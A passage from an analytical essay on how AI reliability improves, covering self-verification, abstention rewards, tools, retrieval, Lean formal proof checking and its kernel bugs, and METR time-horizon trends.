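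*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model to check its own solutions instead of using a separate verifier. Combining the model's verdicts with a majority vote gave consistently better results than the vote alone. Training the model to both solve and verify also improved its answers on mathematics benchmarks.

### Declining to answer

A verifier can also leave a question unanswered when nothing passes. The error rate among the remaining answers falls, but so does the number of answers. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that either certifies a solution or declines to. On 185 problems, the underlying model was right 155 times:

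| | Problems | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 105 | 97 | 8 | 92.4% |
| Declined | 80 | 58 | 22 | 72.5% |
| All | 185 | 155 | 30 | 83.8% |

Theoria passed 63% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.3. It roughly halved the error rate, a gain of 0.3 nines, by declining 43% of the problems. Most of the answers it declined were right.

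Two mathematics agents show the same choice on unpublished research problems. According to InfoQ (2026), experts judged six solutions from Google DeepMind's Aletheia publishable after minor revisions. On the other four problems, Aletheia reported no solution or ran out of time. In a later round with different problems, *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports nine submissions, of which referees accepted six, asked for major revisions to one and rejected two. Both agents solved six of ten problems, but readers of ProofCouncil's proofs also had to find the three that failed. Aletheia's six accepted answers without a failure are far too few to establish even one nine.

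Aletheia was less selective on a larger set. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that Aletheia claimed to have solved 212 of 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The resulting paper presents four novel solutions, so mathematicians had about 53 claims to examine for each novel solution. Some of the other claims may have been correct but already in the literature.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline to answer without a separate verifier. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages guessing, because a wrong answer earns no less than "I don't know". An obvious remedy is to give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate reward c for declining. A model then maximises its average reward by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds c. Setting c to 0.8 gives the same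 threshold as treating the harm of an accepted error as four times the value of a success.

In practice, this reward often produced models that always declined. Once a model declines almost every time, it rarely succeeds, and the training signal that would push it back towards solving problems nearly vanishes. Arora and colleagues therefore maximised a different quantity:

(1 − c) · ln(success rate) + c · ln(1 − error rate)

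The logarithm of the success rate falls without limit as the rate approaches zero, so training still pushes the model to solve problems. A single model with 4 billion parameters was trained at five levels of caution, and a sentence in the prompt selects the level.

On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, moving from the least to the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Both rates are shares of all problems, including those the model declined. If the least cautious setting answered every problem, it solved about 21%, while the most cautious setting solved about 18%, got 9% wrong and declined 73%. By the odds rule, the added caution worked like a verifier with a ratio of about 7.6. That is a good filter, but a third of the remaining answers were still wrong because the model was usually wrong without it.

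Caution can increase success. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, where opening a mined square ends the game, a fallback reward of 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the error rate from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid mines and so reached safer positions from which it could finish more puzzles.

Arora and colleagues compared the model's performance on AIME after 200, 400 and 800 training steps, or one, two and four times the compute. At each doubling, the model had a higher success rate for the same error rate. A developer could therefore train longer to recover the successes lost to caution. But three measurements on one small model are too few to estimate a scaling exponent, and they leave scaling laws for this behaviour to future work. They also did not test coding agents or long tasks, where it is harder to define a safe way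 to stop.

### Who handles the declined cases?

A model that gets stuck can tell the user, undo its changes or pass the task to another model. If the verifier accepts a share A of the cases, the error rate of the whole system is

total error = A · (error among accepted answers) + (1 − A) · (error among declined cases)

where the last term depends on whoever takes over. If experts handled Theoria's 80 declined problems perfectly, the total error would be 8 in 185, or about 1.4 nines. They would redo 58 answers that were already right in order to correct 22 wrong ones. That is 3.6 cases for each error corrected, so the arrangement pays off only if an error costs more than 3.6 times as much as handling a case.

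This cost grows as the model improves. The next table assumes a verifier that passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Model's accuracy | Declined per 10,000 tasks | Errors among them | Cases handled per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,350 | 900 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 585 | 90 | 6.5 |
| 99.9% | 509 | 9 | 57 |
| 99.99% | 501 | 0.9 | 557 |

At high accuracy, nearly all the cases a verifier declines are false alarms. People still handle about 500 cases, but they correct a tenth as many errors with each added nine. For later nines, a verifier therefore has to pass almost every right answer as well as reject wrong ones.

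Declining cases that nobody else then handles can do more harm than the errors it prevents. Iyengar examined a judge of code patches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. When an agent made only one attempt at each problem, using the judge to filter its patches cut the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge also rejected correct patches.

Passing a case to another model is cheaper than passing it to a person, but the second model will often fail on the same case. In Iyengar's data, the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 submitted systems all failed the same 26 of the 500 problems. Even choosing the best system for each problem would therefore reach only 94.8%, or 1.3 nines, though some of the 26 may be faulty tasks that no system could pass.

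## Can tools, retrieval and formal checkers avoid the power law?

Tools can remove whole classes of error for very little compute, but they don't correct a model that has misunderstood the task. If the model enters the wrong sum, a calculator will still return that sum's answer, and a formal checker will accept a valid proof even if the model has stated the wrong theorem. Once a tool has removed the errors it can fix, the compute needed for the next nine depends on how quickly the remaining errors fall as compute increases.

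### Where a model with a tool still fails

Suppose each failed attempt counts only under the first thing that went wrong. The total error is then a simple sum:

total error = failure to call the tool + wrong input to it + the tool's own error + misuse of the result

Suppose a model gets 10% of arithmetic word problems wrong, 8% because it miscalculates and 2% because it misreads the problem. If it always uses a calculator, its error rate falls to 2%, because it still enters the wrong calculation when it misreads a problem. Reliability rises from 1 nine to 1.7. At the median exponent from Krajewski and colleagues' benchmarks, the same fivefold cut in error would take about 6,000 times the training compute.

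The new starting level is 2%, and a better calculator cannot lower it. The next nine requires the model to misread only 0.2% of problems, so the compute multiple now depends on the exponent for misreading alone. That exponent may be lower than the one for calculation. In this invented case, calculation errors fall with an exponent of 0.5 and misreadings with an exponent of 0.2:

error = 8% · C^(−0.5) + 2% · C^(−0.2)

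The calculator removes the first term. The table gives the training compute needed, as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Target error | Without the calculator | With the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 53 | 1 |
| 1% | 400 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 3.9 million | 3.2 million |
| 0.01% | 320 billion | 320 billion |

The calculator saves a lot of compute at first but almost none by the fourth nine, because more training would have removed the calculation errors anyway. A tool helps more with later nines if it removes the errors that training reduces most slowly.

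### Calculation and the choice of tool

*T1* (2025), a paper on small language models, gives a theoretical argument for handing arithmetic to a tool. The model has to decide whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. There are about 2M³ combinations of a, b and c. Without a tool, a nearly optimal learner has to memorise an amount of information that grows as M³, so extending the range of numbers tenfold means memorising 1,000 times as much. With a tool that checks sums, the learner doesn't have to memorise any of the combinations.

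The bound treats every sum as a separate fact. A model that has learned to add column by column doesn't need a table of sums, so the bound probably overstates how hard arithmetic is. It applies better to facts that follow no rule, such as birth dates.

Earlier experiments showed that models can learn to call tools reliably, at least in simple settings. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) trained models on one task after another. When training also repeated examples from earlier tasks, the models learned to use the tools almost perfectly and did far better at arithmetic than models without tools. Without the repetition, the models with tools learned new tasks more accurately but forgot more of the old ones. Later training can therefore cause models to start failing to call the tool again.

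Choosing the right tool gets harder when there are many of them, because the right one is more likely to have close look-alikes. *Chain-of-Tools* (2025) tested models on a pool of up to 999 tools. Its method beat the baseline at choosing the right tool by more than 10%, but it still sometimes called a familiar tool when the question needed one that had not appeared in training, a mistake that more accurate tools would not prevent.

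### Looking up rare facts

Rare facts are hard to store in a model's weights because each one takes up space and must appear in the training data often enough for the model to learn it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) cites a ceiling of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The invented facts in its experiments contained 11.9 bits each, so a model with 1.7 billion parameters could hold at most about 290 million of them, and storing ten times as many would take ten times the parameters.

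Learning can fall far short of that ceiling. In one run, a model saw 10,000 facts 24 times each and then recalled only 41% of them. The run used a training method that permits only small changes to the weights, so ordinary training may do better.

A database needs to hold each fact only once. The model has to learn to search the database and read the results, but its parameter count doesn't limit how many facts the database can hold.

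Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested this approach with 1.4 trillion tokens of text, mostly web pages. For each question, a small model called a retriever finds the three most relevant passages of 256 words and adds them to the prompt. They varied the size of the datastore, which is the collection the retriever searches, and measured the effect on several tasks:

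- On two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, accuracy rose steadily with the size of the datastore. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, searching fewer than 100 billion tokens, beat the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval.
- On MMLU's exam questions, a larger datastore also helped, but not enough for a smaller model to overtake a larger one.
- On MedQA, a set of questions from medical exams, the results were mixed, and only the weaker Llama 2 7B gained much.

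Shao and colleagues suspect that the two exam benchmarks depend more on reasoning and that the datastore lacked suitable sources. Biomedical articles made up less than 0.5% of the datastore.

Building the datastore takes much less compute than training on the same text. The retriever has 177 million parameters and processes each token once, so processing the whole collection takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that text would take about 120 times as much. But searching adds compute to every question, and the simple index that Shao and colleagues used compares each question with every stored passage.

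Retrieval may also improve the exponent. In the long-tail model with s = 1, each additional nine requires ten times as many facts, and randomly collected text has to grow 100-fold to include them.

| Method | Compute multiple per nine | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on random text | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| Indexing random text | 100 | 0.5 |
| Indexing a list with one entry per fact | 10 | 1 |

Indexing needs less compute because the retriever stays the same size, while a model that memorises the facts has to grow. The error still follows a power law in all three cases. The calculation also assumes that search stays just as accurate as the datastore grows. Shao and colleagues saw no obvious levelling off, which is encouraging, but they did not measure these exponents.

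Retrieval fails if the fact is missing from the datastore or if the search ranks other passages above the right one. If m is the share of questions on which this happens, then

total error = (1 − m) · (error with the right passage) + m · (error without it)

Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions when it has the right passage and on half of them when it doesn't:

| Share of questions where retrieval fails | Total error | Nines |
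|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| 0% | 1% | 2.0 |

Even with perfect retrieval, the model would fail in the 1% of cases where it misuses a correct passage. Benchmark scores for final answers combine these failures with retrieval failures, so a developer has to measure separately how often the right passage appears among the results.

### What a formal checker guarantees

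Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the language as built around a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts it took.

A sound kernel never passes a wrong proof, so under the odds rule there is no ceiling on resampling. If a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, the accepted proof is as trustworthy as one from a model that succeeds every time. Pass@k then measures reliability, because the checker picks out the correct attempt.

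The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel had skipped a check on part of a definition. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

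Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Researchers had gone looking for these bugs, so they don't show how often a second checker would catch an accidental error.

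An error can also lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used a bug in Lean's text-handling code to make a short, nonsensical proof appear to pass.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that discoveries of such bugs spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. But Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. For now, the kernel accepting a false proof seems a smaller risk than a correct proof of the wrong statement.

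### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A formal proof establishes exactly the statement written in the formal language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

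Nobody could prove this version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives some idea of how often formal and written statements differ. The company published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and about 45% came with Lean code. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena found that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results (13%) did not state the paper's main theorem.

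These were mostly gaps in coverage rather than misunderstandings. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promised to add more formalisations as it obtained them.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena confirms that none of the three had Lean code. A complete formal proof would have exposed the error, but the withdrawals are weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. All three came from a single mistake, and about 55% of the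 manuscripts had no Lean code, so even a mistake in a manuscript picked at random would more likely than not have been in one without it. The mathematician Alex Townsend, quoted by Retraction Watch, expects more errors to turn up.

A verified theorem doesn't guarantee that the written paper is correct either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an OpenAI model a true statement about a cubic polynomial and a proof that factored the polynomial incorrectly. When they asked for that proof in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the right factors. Anyone who took the Lean code as a check on the original argument would have missed the mistake.

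Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a reader who wants to reuse the lemma still has to check it by hand.

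A formal proof can also cover only part of what a paper claims. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture, which is enough to disprove it. The papers go further and claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

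### Long statements are harder to check

How hard a formal statement is to check depends largely on its length, including any new definitions. OpenAI's result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function has a nine-line statement that uses a standard definition of the function, and Leech and colleagues see little room for error in it. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of them.

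Suppose each line independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake that changes the meaning. A nine-line statement is then right 99.9% of the time, or three nines, but a 5,600-line one is right only 57% of the time. Three nines for the longer statement would require fewer than one such mistake in about 5.6 million lines.

The calculation leaves out the evidence from the proof itself. Many mistakes in a definition would make the theorem false and so unprovable. Xena considers Axiom's success in proving the classification theorem by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. A proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

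Very long proofs also take a lot of computing power to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena reports that an attempt to compile it ran out of memory, and that the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Proofs about software

Lean can also prove that a program meets a specification. Testing takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to establish three nines, but a proof covers every possible input. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk from March, describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean, checked that the new code passed the library's test suite, and then proved the code correct.

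The meaning of "correct" depends on the specification. A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this specification, although it compresses nothing. The specification doesn't cover speed or memory use either, so a developer who cares about them needs further requirements or ordinary tests.

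*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes another example, con-leche, a checker for Lean that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would let the checker accept a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent.

Bugs in the compiler or supporting software could still make con-leche accept a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions run on different compilers and supporting software, which are unlikely to contain the same bug. In November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

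These methods are beginning to reach widely used software. Another talk titled *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) presents a project to verify the protocol and Rust code of Signal, a messaging service with more than 100 million users. A proof about the code would not prevent a user from sending a message to the wrong person.

### Which errors remain?

Formal checkers work where people can write down precisely what counts as success. This is possible for much of mathematics, many algorithms and parts of larger programs, such as encryption. It is much harder for a medical diagnosis, a legal brief or safe driving, where success depends on facts about the world or on what someone wants. A developer can still use a checker for part of such a job, such as verifying the arithmetic in a tax return, but the checker would not detect a second income that the client forgot to mention.

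Even with a checker, a model can fail by finding no proof. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Even if all of these solutions had flawless formal proofs, about 94% of the problems would remain unsolved. Finding no proof is safer than giving a wrong answer, but it is still a failure if the user needs a solution. The power law may well persist here. If success rates are spread out near zero, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for mathematics problems, the share left unsolved falls as a power of the number of attempts.

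The other kind of error is a valid proof of the wrong statement. More attempts do not reduce this error, because every attempt starts from the same mistaken statement. It becomes less common only if models get better at understanding what people mean or if people check the statements. No one has measured an exponent for these errors. If they fall as slowly as ordinary benchmark errors, each additional nine would again take about 250,000 times the training compute.

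Human review can lower the starting level, just as the calculator did. If a model writes the wrong specification 1% of the time and a reviewer catches nine in ten of those mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.1%, or three nines of reliability. A second reviewer adds a fourth nine only if they catch mistakes the first one missed.

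## Have nines arrived at a steady pace so far?

Since 2019, the length of the software tasks that leading AI agents can complete half the time has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. If every minute of a task carries the same risk of failure, a constant growth rate would add nines at a steady pace on a task of fixed length. The pace would be one nine about every 23 months at the growth rate first measured, and one every 12 months at the latest rate. But the measurements cover only success rates of 50% and 80%, both below one nine, so the pace of later nines is an extrapolation.

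### Time horizons

The measurements come from METR, which pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for how the success rate falls as human working time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which this curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

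*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

### From horizons to nines

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon H is then the agent's half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length T is

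success = 2^(−T/H)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is the formula that Sinha and colleagues used for tasks made of many steps, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Setting success equal to p and solving for T gives the horizon at any other success rate:

T = H · log₂(1/p)

Since log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, the 99% horizon is H/69, and by the same calculation the 99.9% horizon is H/693. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, would complete 35-minute tasks 99% of the time and 3.5-minute tasks 99.9% of the time.

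When failures are rare, the error on a task of fixed length is about 0.69 · T/H. Cutting that error tenfold requires a horizon ten times as long, or about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). The next table follows a one-hour task, starting from the date when an agent first succeeds at it half the time.

| Success on a one-hour task | 50% horizon needed | Wait if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months |
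|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 6.6 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 69 hours | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 693 hours | 66 months | 34 months |

This calculation uses only calendar time, so it needs no estimate of how error falls with compute.

### The gap between 50% and 80% success

The constant-risk model predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but the measured ratios are higher. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 below are METR's, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

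| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 14 |

Until 2025 the horizons for 50% and 80% success grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively, according to Kwa and colleagues. After METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, some commentators concluded that the trends had diverged and that agents were getting much better at long tasks without becoming equally dependable on short ones.

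A growing ratio would slow the arrival of nines. METR's own curve makes this easy to calculate, because it has a second constant, β, for how steeply success falls with task length. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the horizon at success rate p as

T = H · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On this curve, error on short tasks is proportional to (T/H)^β, so each nine takes 3.3/β doublings.

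| Curve | Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Months per nine at one doubling per 7 months | Months per nine at one doubling per 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 3.1 | H/69 | 23 | 12 |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 4 | H/99 | 23 | 12 |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 | 5.7 | H/312 | 29 | 15 |
| METR's curve, β = 0.5 | 16 | H/9,801 | 47 | 24 |

Nines arrive at a steady pace on all of these curves as long as β stays the same, but each nine takes twice as long at β = 0.5 as at β = 1. If β is falling from one generation of models to the next, reliability on short tasks improves more slowly than the 50% trend suggests.

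However, the divergence may be partly an artefact of the fit. METR's curve has only two constants, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. Success on a few long tasks flattens the whole curve, even if the agent does no worse on short ones. METR warned in January 2026 that better performance on very hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon for this reason. METR also found that its fitting program had been applying an unintended penalty, and corrected this in March. Two days after the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. If the 80% estimate had stayed the same, the ratio would have fallen from 14 to 11.

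Other ways of fitting the data change the ratio even more. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public data and got slopes of 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, which imply ratios of 3.7 and 3.5, close to the constant-risk prediction. In METR's newer data, though, only one of ten leading models had a slope above one, so the rest had ratios of four or more. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which changed the 80% horizons by a factor of about ten. Moss also found that four reasonable models of progress fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

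### Does the risk stay constant during a task?

Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026. Zhao quotes the new conclusion that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life", and that the risk instead declines as a task goes on. Ord's change of mind followed an analysis by Fergus Hamilton, who fitted curves of the form

success = e^(−(T/s)^κ)

where s is a time scale and κ equals one if the risk is constant. Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. On these curves each nine takes 3.3/κ doublings, or 13 to 20 months at one doubling per 3.6 months.

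Zhao objects that a curve drawn across different tasks cannot show how risk changes within any one of them. Suppose agents have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. The risk of failure is constant within every task, but the average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. The apparent risk falls from 27% in the first hour to about 6% an hour between the fourth and the eighth, because agents still succeed on the easier tasks at lengths where they nearly always fail on the harder ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original essay.

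Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had the same chance of failing in each minute of every task, six attempts at one task would all end the same way less than 10% of the time. Its 50% success rate on such tasks therefore comes more from differences between tasks than from luck on each attempt.

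Repeated attempts test the constant-risk model better. If the risk is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind. The task length at which an agent succeeds four times in a row half the time should then be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that this length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average, so agents repeat their successes more often than the model predicts.

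In Zhao's model, this result means that total risk grows as about the 1.6th power of task length. Either the risk rises during a task, as it would if early mistakes led to later ones, or the difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs. The first explanation would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that most models made more errors after seeing their own earlier mistakes. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because no agent has attempted the same task at several lengths.

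The evidence for a rising risk is also uneven. When Zhao compared only attempts made in separate batches, the 95% intervals ruled out a constant or falling average risk for all five leading models in METR's older data and three of five in the newer data. When Zhao used all pairs of attempts but only tasks that people had been timed on, the intervals ruled out a constant or falling risk in none of the ten cases. The calculation also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.

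These results complicate the link between horizons and nines. A horizon can lengthen because an agent solves more kinds of task or because it fails less often on tasks it can already do, and only the second makes it more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that greater capability does not automatically make an agent more reliable, so researchers have to measure the two separately. Merlet Echavarría's figures are averages over many models, so they do not show whether consistency is improving from one generation to the next.

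### Has the pace changed?

Horizons now double about twice as fast as they did in METR's original trend. The estimates for 2024 and 2025 below come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). The latest estimate comes from METR's November 2026 update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The last column assumes constant risk.

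| Period | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Implied time per nine |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend to 2025 | 210 days | 23 months |
| 2024 | 185 days | 20 months |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 15 months |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 12 months |

The implied pace has been steady only over short periods. The single-year figures are based on few models, and Greenblatt thought progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. But the latest estimate also supports the conclusion that the pace has not been steady over longer periods.

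According to Faisal, the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Measurement had been getting harder all year. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because, Cotra explains, the best models were solving nearly all of the tasks. There were few very long tasks, and METR had to estimate the human time for many of them instead of measuring it. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable on the tasks it then had.

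METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Success on open-ended tasks is harder to score, and models do worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one such task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A single trend line is less informative if progress differs this much between kinds of work.

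The human working times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would change the estimate of 12 months per nine by about a month. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would shift the date of every nine by about four months but leave the interval between nines the same.

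The check could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong.

Equal multiples of human time are also not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to convert human time into AI difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under the constant-risk model, both add one nine on a short task. Some of the fast growth in horizons may have occurred because models were in the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

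### Benchmarks and everyday work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents are less reliable on ordinary work. OpenAI published figures from its own research teams in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed without human help 46% (0.3 nines) of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% (0.7 nines) of checks on training runs but only 25% (0.1 nines) of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

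Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with METR's trend at 80% success. Estimates based on METR's data were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the METR-based estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicted.

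Naam estimated the METR horizons in this comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone to complete, an objection that Naam addresses. A gap of this size is still hard to dismiss, but a few months of data from one company are too little to establish a separate trend for everyday work.

OpenAI's figures also suggest a flat curve. If an agent completes three-hour tasks 46% of the time, the constant-risk model predicts an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, more than four times the 12 minutes implied by Naam's comparison. The two figures may describe different models and tasks. If the curve is flat, though, nines on ordinary work are further apart than the constant-risk model predicts.

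### Why the pace might be steady

Nines would arrive at a steady pace under a simple model of how developers work. At each release, developers fix the most common remaining failures, since rare ones are not worth the effort until the common ones are gone. If each type of failure is 10% less frequent than the one before it, and every release fixes the ten most common types, then each release cuts the failure rate to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its previous value. Each nine therefore takes about 2.2 releases, however many came before, and the horizon grows exponentially because it is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

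In this account, the pace increases if developers fix more types of failure per release or if one fix removes several types at once. Reinforcement learning may have helped developers fix more types per release, because it offers a systematic way to correct any failure that a program can detect. That would fit the faster growth since 2024 and the weaker results on tasks that are hard to score.

A steady pace depends on failure types becoming exponentially rarer. If they instead follow a Zipf tail, as in the long-tail model of training, each nine takes several times as many releases as the last. The two patterns can look alike between 50% and 80% success. To tell them apart, researchers would need counts of failures by type over several generations of models.

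### Few data above 99%

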